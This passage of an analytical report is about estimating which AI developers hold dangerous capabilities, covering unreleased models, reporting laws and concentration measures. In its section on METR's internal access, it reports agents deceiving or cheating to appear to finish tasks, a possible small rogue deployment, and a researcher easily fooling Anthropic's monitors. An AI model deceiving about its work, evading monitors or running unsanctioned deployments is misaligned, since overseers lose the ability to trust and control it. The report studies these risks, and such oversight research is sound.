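The cheap model has almost caught up with the other model on success rates, but has fallen much further behind it on the length of attack.

A capability table records whether a developer passes a fixed cutoff, so it behaves like the success rate. If methods and chips keep improving for everyone, a column such as "completes The Last Ones" should gradually fill with 1s, even if the leaders are far ahead on harder tasks. Fogelson and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous capabilities where most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes some threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. They note that other aspects of misuse, such as the number of targets an attacker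 can reach and the ability to adapt to defenders, have no such threshold.

A monitor of network attack capability needs to decide whether it cares about a fixed level of ability or an advantage over current defences, since only the fixed level is bound to spread. Many small companies will go on running poorly defended networks, and more developers will have models that can break into them. Owners of the best-defended networks can use the newest models to find and fix flaws. As long as the spending gap lasts, there might be only a few developers whose models can break into networks defended with the best current models.

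These results concern the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even where the gap eventually closes, it first widens and may take a long time to close. With the numbers in the loss example, it would be years before more than a few developers had a new capability.

### Estimating who has the staff

Developers need people who know how to train models, as well as money and chips. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to count such people at firms outside the well-known AI companies. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 consultancies offering machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total. Their median estimate was that 1,121 of those employees were machine-learning researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

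The researchers checked employees' LinkedIn profiles with three keyword filters and three language models, each of which gave a yes or no. They measured how often each method was wrong by comparing its answers with hand labels for 585 résumés. A statistical model then combined the six answers into a probability for each employee, taking into account that the methods tend to make mistakes on the same résumés. Where the team had only keyword totals for a company, it simulated the individual answers.

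The combined method recognised 79% of researchers and correctly rejected 93% of everyone else. When researchers are rare, most of the people flagged would still not be researchers. In a company with 100,000 employees, 100 of them researchers, a check with those error rates would find 79 of the researchers and wrongly flag about 7,400 other people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model's starting assumption about the share of staff who are researchers, which was 10% for the smallest firms and 0.1% for the largest.

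The study estimated that Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees, had nine researchers. Schons and colleagues themselves call this figure implausibly low and blame assumptions designed for consultancies. For firms of that size, the model started from a share of 1%, or 20 people, and the team halved all estimates that relied on simulated answers. Those two assumptions would give ten without any information about Anthropic.

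Some firms were also tested directly. Of 97 companies approached, 20 applied and eight did a three-day trial, in which they had to extend an existing research project with a new method for removing knowledge from a language model. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three scored over 90%. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30% to 40% on the same task, but those models date from the summer of 2025. As agents take over more of this work, the number of researchers will be a weaker guide to what a company can build.

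The trials are good evidence that skilled people work outside the main AI companies, but weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the study counted someone as a researcher if they could, for instance, train a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019. The search was in English and relied on LinkedIn, so it probably missed many people outside Western countries. Among AI developers, the same method would be least reliable for companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which outsiders most need to know more about.

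### What usage shares measure

Different measures of usage put different developers first. OpenAI has around a billion users. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says Anthropic had higher revenue in the summer of 2026, reportedly running at $65 billion a year against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Neither company led in the spring by tokens used on OpenRouter, the model marketplace. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, reported that the most-used model there was MiMo-V2-Pro from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, and that Xiaomi's share was three times OpenAI's.

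OpenRouter publishes unusually detailed data, but its customers are mostly people building software who can switch models easily and have reason to look for a low price. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that could be matched to a named model in one week. Measured by spending, however, OpenAI ranks first on the platform with 26.4%, or about $2.4 billion a year, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics*. That is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, so even a precise OpenRouter share would leave out nearly all of the company's business.

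Vantage's figures are also for providers, meaning whoever runs the model. Anthropic appears once under its own name, with 17.0% of spending, and again through Amazon's cloud, with 6.5%. Hosts such as DeepInfra have their own entries, although they mainly run other developers' models. Counting each provider as a developer would therefore count some developers twice and mistake hosts for developers.

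Even if every token were assigned to the right developer, a large share of tokens would not show that a developer has a dangerous capability. Customers use most models for ordinary work such as writing code or summarising documents, and often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first in usage but only tenth on a general index of ability. Applying a concentration formula to token shares would therefore measure market concentration, not how many developers hold the capability.

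A developer with a small share of usage may still have the capability. Mythos Preview had no public usage when it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Developers are most likely to restrict access in this way for their most dangerous models. Low usage may even be a sign that the developer found something worrying, though far more often it is a sign that few people want the model.

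Usage data are more helpful for finding developers that are missing from the table. Xiaomi was not in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, yet it had a model in the top ten for general ability. Someone who checked the OpenRouter rankings would have known to add it.

### Why downloads do not count developers

The closest measure of an open-weight model's usage is often the number of downloads from a site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish their weights. If 10,000 people download Kimi K3, up to 10,000 more may be able to use its capabilities, but prevalence does not change unless one of them trains the model further and becomes a holder too.

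Download counts are also an inaccurate measure of users. A company may download the same files every time it starts a new server, which inflates the count. But a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can share copies that the original site doesn't record. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 probably reach it through a host, so they don't appear in the download figures.

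The risk of misuse depends more on how many people could run the model than on how many have downloaded it. The number who could run it depends on the hardware it needs and the price of renting that hardware. As computing gets cheaper, more people may be able to run it, even if the developer never publishes another model.

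## Capabilities in unreleased models

Test scores, catch-up times and usage records nearly all start from the day a model becomes available outside the company that made it. The developer has the model earlier, sometimes by months, and uses it for its own work. It may then offer the model only to selected customers, or to nobody. Public tests therefore show when a capability became visible, and outsiders usually can't establish how much earlier the developer acquired it.

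### The delay before a capability becomes visible

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could enter the capability table under at least four dates. The first is 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities at first. OpenAI released the model on 4 September, and AISI published its Zero Energy results at the start of December. Someone who accepts only independent tests would date the capability almost four months after OpenAI's first warning. Even the August date is probably late, because an earlier checkpoint may have had the capability before anyone at OpenAI tested for it.

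Outside testers have tended to arrive late too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company's staff may have been using the model for a long time. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worries mainly that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company during that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The same delay also distorts catch-up times:

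observed gap = true gap + (follower's delay − leader's delay)

A developer's delay is the time between acquiring a capability and showing it in public. Suppose a follower acquires a capability seven months after the leader. If the leader's delay is four months and the follower's is one, the follower will appear to be only four months behind.

When the observed gap between two developers is short, even the order in which they reached a capability is uncertain. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and both models could complete The Last Ones. If Anthropic had a model that could do this three weeks before its announcement, and OpenAI had one six weeks before its release, then OpenAI was first by five days. Neither company has published the dates needed to tell which was first.

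Release delays are probably longest for the most dangerous capabilities, since these call for new safeguards, vetted customers and talks with governments. If so, catch-up times on ordinary benchmarks will not measure how long companies hold a dangerous capability before releasing it.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one company's software would not fix them. The companies said that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

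Three days before, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move to those newer methods at once. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) reported that the notice mentioned discoveries by "frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies" but did not name them. The plural implied at least two holders. Within a week, the public count went from none to at least two unnamed companies, and then to two named ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, although both had made their discoveries well before then.

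It is hard to say exactly what capability OpenAI and Anthropic hold. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did, or whether the two companies found the same weakness. A broad column, such as "can help experts find new mathematical weaknesses in deployed cryptography", gets a 1 for both companies, but a narrower one, such as "can find a practical attack on a deployed standard without expert help", has to stay blank. Without exact dates, outsiders also cannot tell which company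 was first or how long the other took.

Anthropic could publish some earlier findings because they did not affect any system in use. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers can check such results. Testers can also give the same problem to another developer's model, provided that model has not read the answer, but the December findings give them no problem to try on Gemini or Kimi.

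Outsiders know that Anthropic and OpenAI hold this capability only because both companies, and the government they had told, chose to say so. Suppose each holder independently discloses such a finding with probability q. Two disclosures would then suggest roughly 2/q holders, which is 2.5 if q is 80% and eight if q is 25%. Nobody knows q, and it surely differs between developers. A company that wants its government's trust has reasons to report a weakness, while one that works with an intelligence service may have strong reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI also coordinated their announcement, so their disclosures weren't really independent.

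The case offers some weak evidence about other developers. Two companies made the discovery within months of each other, apparently without sharing methods, so it is less likely to have needed a rare trick. That should raise the estimate for Google more than for a developer whose models are well behind on mathematics. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. They evidently take seriously the possibility that someone else will find the same thing, but this is a judgement about the future and no reason to enter a 1 for any other developer today.

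### What METR saw inside four companies

Some outsiders have examined unreleased models directly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and combined the results with what the companies disclosed about their use of AI agents.

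The agents were strongest on tasks where progress is easy to check. They could find software flaws, speed up programs and rebuild existing software, finishing projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. This matters for network attacks because breaking into a well-defended company takes stealth as well as skill at finding flaws. On hard tasks, the agents also routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Some apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating, so anyone filling in a cell from such a test needs to read how the model passed.

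METR also asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. No test of a public model could have established this, because the answer depends on each company's own computers and monitoring. To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

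The summary gives findings for AI agents at the four companies together. It is good evidence that at least one company had each ability but doesn't reliably show which ones did, so it can't fill four separate cells. Inside access also doesn't remove the reporting delay. METR's report covered February and March but appeared on 19 May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

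METR's exercise did not cover five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. It also did not cover Moonshot, so it included none of the leading Chinese makers of open-weight models.

### Anthropic's pace of research

Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic more closely to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, an ability that would help a developer acquire every other capability sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on this between August and October. The team studied internal scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training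 computation did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. If a follower keeps improving at the old pace, six months of Anthropic's work would be worth 6.6 months of the follower's at the low end and over 17 at the high end. The low figure would barely change a forecast of when the follower catches up, but the high one would make it badly wrong.

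Readers cannot narrow the range themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they must take on trust from METR. Lorica notes that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

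METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's July entry for that threshold should therefore be left blank, and the public didn't learn until 5 November that an informed outsider would leave it blank. METR published no matching assessment of OpenAI or Google alongside the review, so the doubled pace can't simply be assumed to apply to them.

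### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

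OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months with access limited to an agreed scope, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), though it secured the right to explain those limits in public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

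| Arrangement | Developers covered | What outsiders examine | Main limit for a capability table |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Most capable internal models and their use | Summary combines the companies |
| METR, research pace | Anthropic | Internal scores, computing, staffing, interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR, embedded team | Anthropic | Risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
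| Apollo, four-month pilot | OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight | Concerns behaviour more than skill |
| Transluce, six-week pilot | OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | Concerns behaviour more than skill |

The OpenAI pilots will probably add few entries to a capability table. Apollo aims to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation. Neither aims to test whether an unreleased model can break a cipher or coach a novice through virology. An evaluator may still find such an ability, but would have to report it under rules written for another purpose.

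METR has people at both companies, so it could eventually run the same dangerous-capability tests on their newest internal models in the same month, which would give outsiders two comparable results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Legal duties to report

Companies can refuse to give voluntary access, so legal requirements matter. California, the European Union and New York all have laws for developers of the largest models, but none of these laws provides a public register of which capabilities each developer's models have.

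California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 comes closest to covering unreleased models. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. The public can see the developer's safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a report summarizing its risk assessments. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include events such as harm from a loss of control, but a company doesn't have to report the discovery of a new capability in testing by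 itself.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the computation used to train a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, but the list does not record what each model can do. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a fuller confidential report by the time they put a model on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, so a model that never leaves the company may be exempt from most of these duties.

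New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Like California's rule, this requirement mostly covers things that have gone wrong.

These duties still fall short of prompt notice of a new capability. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and that it assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. Most other governments have less information. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

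A government may therefore have a more complete record than the public does of which developers hold dangerous capabilities. US officials knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone announced them, and California may receive summaries about models the public hasn't heard of. Researchers who publish counts of these developers rely on the less complete public record.

### Which way the errors run

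Unreleased models make the public count of holders too low. The size of the undercount depends on how fast a capability is spreading and how long developers take to reveal it. If one more developer acquires it every two months and each takes three months to reveal it, then on average 1.5 holders are hidden at any time. If the capability spreads twice as fast, three are hidden, even if the delay stays at three months. Developers that never reveal it add to the undercount.

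Public data can also make the leaders look closer to the rest than they are. This can happen when leaders hold models back for longer, as in the seven-month example, or even when delays are equal. Suppose every developer releases models two months after building them, and the leader gains two points of ability a month while a follower gains one. The leader then has four points of unreleased progress and the follower has two, so the true gap is two points wider than the public one. METR's finding about Anthropic makes such a difference in pace more plausible, though nobody has measured the followers' pace internally.

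This bias is less certain than the undercount, because followers also have unreleased models, such as Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that looks six months behind might have a much stronger model in training, and if that developer is Chinese, none of the arrangements for inside access would reveal it.

Overlooking developers that hold a capability makes it look more concentrated than it is, while overlooking one developer's unreleased lead makes the field look more even than it is. The first error is probably the larger problem for older capabilities, such as completing The Last Ones, because several developers have had time to match them without being tested. The second may matter more for the newest capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in deployed cryptography, because the public may not yet know they exist.

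## Counting holders and measuring concentration

Once a compiler has filled in as much of the capability table as the evidence allows, the next step is to summarize it in numbers. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this section uses an invented table of five developers and five dangerous capabilities, with no blanks for now.

| Developer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
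| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prevalence | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

Breadth is the sum of a row, and prevalence is the sum of a column. In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) computed the same sums for countries and the products they export, and called them diversification and ubiquity. A developer gets a 1 whenever at least one of its models reaches the cutoff, but a country gets a 1 only if the product's share of its exports is at least as large as the product's share of world trade. A big economy can therefore export a lot of a product and still get a 0.

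Both sums depend on how the compiler divides up the capabilities. Suppose capability 1 were split into two columns, one for finding software flaws and one for writing exploits. If all five developers could do both, every breadth would rise by one without anyone gaining a skill. Merging capabilities 4 and 5 would produce a column with a prevalence of two, hiding that each has a single holder. Adding prevalences can also count the same developer more than once. Capabilities 3 and 4 have prevalences of two and one, which add up to three, but only A and B hold either capability.

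Capabilities 4 and 5 each have only one holder. Developer A, which has the most capabilities, holds 4 along with 1, 2 and 3. Developer E is a specialist that holds 5 but lacks 2, 3 and 4. The two capabilities therefore have the same prevalence, but rankings that use the whole table can distinguish them.

Specialists like E seem to exist, at least for ordinary skills. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer still did better than expected in every quarter or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, stayed relatively strong at creative writing. But developers improved most where they were furthest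 behind, and they have recently become less specialised. Votes on chat answers are weak evidence about hacking or biology, where a developer might specialise far more.

### Counting when some cells are uncertain

Real columns have blanks, so the count lies between the number of 1s and the number of 1s plus blanks. For AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI has a 1, Moonshot has a 0, and Anthropic and Google have blanks, so the count for these four companies is between one and three.

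Estimated probabilities can say more than a range. Suppose four developers have a 95%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding some capability. The expected number of holders is the sum of the probabilities:

0.95 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.95

This is an average, and the actual count could be anything from zero to four. If the four cells are independent, the chance of exactly one holder is the sum of four products, one for each developer that could be the only holder:

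(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.27

The same method gives a 1% chance of no holders, a 50% chance of exactly two, and about a 78% chance of at most two.

A monitor that can watch only two companies has to choose which two. If it watches the two likeliest holders, the chance that neither of the others has the capability is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, which is lower than the 78% chance that there are at most two holders. In the remaining 37% of cases, the monitor misses at least one holder, even if there are only two or fewer in total.

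### Why the cells are not independent

Developers' chances of having a dangerous capability are unlikely to be independent. Researchers read the same papers, move between companies and copy methods that work, so learning about one developer probably helps us estimate the chances for others. If one developer finds a training method that greatly improves hacking and the method spreads, the chances rise for all of them.

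Some developers also train on the outputs of their rivals' models, a practice called distillation. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six. If the leader acquires a capability, several followers may acquire it from the leader's model. They may also share a weakness if distillation passes on little of a particular skill, as may have happened with Kimi K3 and exploits.

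Even if the developers worked in complete isolation, errors in the evidence could make their cells correlated. A cyber range with an unintended shortcut would give too many developers a 1. Similarly, if a statistical model overestimates how difficult a new test is, its probabilities will be too low for every untested developer.

In the extreme case, a single unknown, the difficulty of the capability, determines all four cells. Suppose the difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The first developer succeeds if it is below 95, the second if it is below 60, the third if it is below 30 and the fourth if it is below 10. Each developer has the same probability of success as before, so the expected number of holders is still 1.95, but the spread around it is different.

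| Number of holders | Independent cells | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The chance that all four developers have the capability is now about six times as high, and the chance of at most two has fallen from 78% to 70%. New evidence also has a much larger effect. If a test shows that the fourth developer has the capability, the other three must have it too, whereas with independent cells their probabilities would not change.

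The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody has measured where for dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence comes from studies of models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the models most likely to be dangerous are also among the most alike.

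Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the denominator is 4.13 and the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

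The same denominator applies to counting holders. If nine developers each had the same chance of holding a capability, and their cells had an average correlation of 0.391, the variance of the count would be 4.13 times as large as under independence, so the standard deviation would roughly double. The 0.391 figure is only an illustration, because it comes from wrong answers about sentences, which are very different from possession of a cyber capability. It is much safer to conclude that treating the cells as independent makes a count look more certain than it is.

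A compiler can allow for some of this by working through a few scenarios. One might assume that the test is sound and another that models can pass it by a shortcut, with separate probabilities for the developers in each. If the compiler then weights the two resulting counts by how likely each scenario is, the combined estimate will usually have a wider spread that better reflects the uncertainty.

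### Shares and the effective number

Prevalence treats every holder alike. Economists who study markets usually want larger companies to count for more, and their standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three developers have 60%, 30% and 10% of usage, the index H is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Two units of usage picked at random would have a 46% chance of belonging to the same developer. The effective number of developers, 1/H, is how many equal-sized developers would produce the same index. Here it is about 2.2, because the third developer is so small.

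According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, and in 1969 Morris Adelman proposed reading it as a number of equal firms. Competition authorities multiply the index by 10,000, so its value in the example would be 4,600. Since 2023, US agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The result depends heavily on what the shares measure. Akimitsu calculated or collected indices for many parts of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) does the same for relationships between companies, such as partnerships and investments, found in public documents.

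| What the shares measure | Source | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider, July 2026 | Akimitsu | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country, 2026 to July | Akimitsu | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Relationships involving AI models, by company | Cen and colleagues | 360 | 27.6 |
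| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | Akimitsu | 8,100 | 1.2 |

This table's figures for where AI models come from, 20 equal developers and fewer than two equal countries, are not counts of developers with a dangerous capability. The 20 comes from a year with 164 "frontier" models, most of which were surely well behind the best. The 27.6 is even further from such a count, because a company gets a large share by having many reported relationships, whatever its models can do. Cen and colleagues expect shares based on revenue to show more concentration.

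The index suits usage because the effect of losing a provider is roughly proportional to its share. If a company with 60% of usage goes offline, most customers have to find an alternative, whereas few people notice the loss of one with 1%. The index also suits computing power, since a developer with 1% of the chips cannot train at nearly the scale of one with 60%. In chip packaging, for example, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the work, so an effective number of 1.2 accurately reflects how much depends on one firm.

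The effective number gives little weight to a developer with few users, even though every developer that holds a dangerous capability adds risk. Suppose a fourth developer gains the capability and takes 1% of total usage from the largest. The shares are now 59%, 30%, 10% and 1%, and the effective number rises only from 2.17 to 2.23. But there is one more company whose model a criminal could misuse, whose weights a spy could steal and whose managers could publish those weights. A holder that keeps its model in-house, with no customers, would not change the index.

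The effective number of holders falls further below the actual count when there are more small holders. If one developer has 91% of usage and nine others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.2, though there are ten holders. Any of the nine small holders could make the capability available to everyone by publishing its model.

Applying the formula to the capability table does not help much. Within a column, each holder has an equal share, so the effective number equals the prevalence. Across the whole invented table, the five developers have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 2 of the twelve 1s, which gives an index of 0.24 and an effective number of 4.2. Capabilities 4 and 5 have only one holder each, even though this overall spread looks fairly even.

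The two kinds of measure can show similar trends, but they are not interchangeable. Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers by usage on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. They also counted developers whose best model was within 100 rating points of the LM Arena leader, close enough to win about 36% of direct comparisons. The count rose 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026. This second measure is closer to prevalence because it counts every developer above the cutoff once, but the cutoff moves with the leader. A developer can therefore drop out of the count without its model getting worse, which should not happen with a fixed cutoff for danger.

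People also disagree about whether the effective number should rise or fall. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, wants more competition in the US market, partly to avoid a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical technology with the same blind spots. A regulator worried about misuse might prefer fewer holders but would still have reason to fear shared blind spots, because a single method might then get around every holder's safeguards.

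### How an open-weight release changes the count

If developer D trains a model with capability 4 and publishes the weights, the prevalence of capability 4 rises from one to two, just as it would if D kept the model closed. But the number of possible users, which only A controlled before, no longer has an upper limit.

Neither usage shares nor download shares would reveal the change if few people chose D's model at first. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses download shares to trace concentration in the open-model market by model, developer and country. These shares show whose models people prefer.

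Counting every company that retrains D's model as a new holder would make the opposite mistake. If ten companies make small changes to the model and the capability survives, prevalence could rise from two to twelve, even though all ten could already use the original. The most useful entry for capability 4 would still be "two holders, one open".

The same distinction matters when the count is uncertain. In the example with probabilities of 95%, 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose only the last developer would publish its weights. The chance that an open-weight model with the capability exists, or soon will, is then 10%. If only the second developer would publish them, the chance is 60%. The expected number of holders is 1.95 in both cases.

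## Ranking developers and capabilities as a network

In the invented table, only A, the broadest developer, has capability 4, and only E, a specialist, has capability 5. Economists who study trade use differences like this to estimate which products are hard to make. They treat a table of countries and products as a network, linking each country to the products it exports, and score the countries and products together. The same calculation on a capability table would score developers for strength and capabilities for difficulty, without anyone deciding beforehand which capabilities are hard.

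### The idea from trade

Hidalgo and Hausmann compare a product to a Lego model and a country to a bucket of Lego pieces. A child can build a model only if their bucket contains all the right pieces, so a list of the models each child has built is some evidence of what is in each bucket. Economists call the pieces "capabilities". For an AI developer, these would be ingredients such as training data, research skills and chips, not the columns of a capability table.

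Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products in Hidalgo and Hausmann's data, so they tie on a simple count. But on average, only 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. The exporters of Malaysia's products also averaged 163 products each, compared with 142 for the exporters of Pakistan's. Hidalgo and Hausmann conclude that Malaysia has more of the unobserved capabilities needed to make products.

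This reasoning fits best when the table is nested, meaning that the capabilities of narrower developers are mostly subsets of those of broader ones. Biogeographers have known of nested patterns for more than 80 years, and researchers have since found them in world trade and among species that depend on each other (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019, *Nestedness in complex networks*). In the invented table, D's only capability is one of C's two, C's two are among B's three, and B's three are among A's four. E breaks the pattern, which makes the two methods below disagree. Without E, the table would be perfectly nested, and both methods would rank the developers in order of breadth.

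### The economic complexity index

Hidalgo and Hausmann start from breadth and prevalence and then average repeatedly across the network. In each round, a developer's new score is the average of its capabilities' previous scores, and a capability's new score is the average of its holders' previous scores:

k_N(d) = (1 / k(d)) · Σ_c M(d,c) · k_{N−1}(c)

k_N(c) = (1 / k(c)) · Σ_d M(d,c) · k_{N−1}(d)

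Here M(d,c) is 1 if developer d holds capability c and 0 otherwise, k(d) is the developer's breadth and k(c) is the capability's prevalence. The first two rounds on the invented table give these scores:

| Developer | Breadth | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
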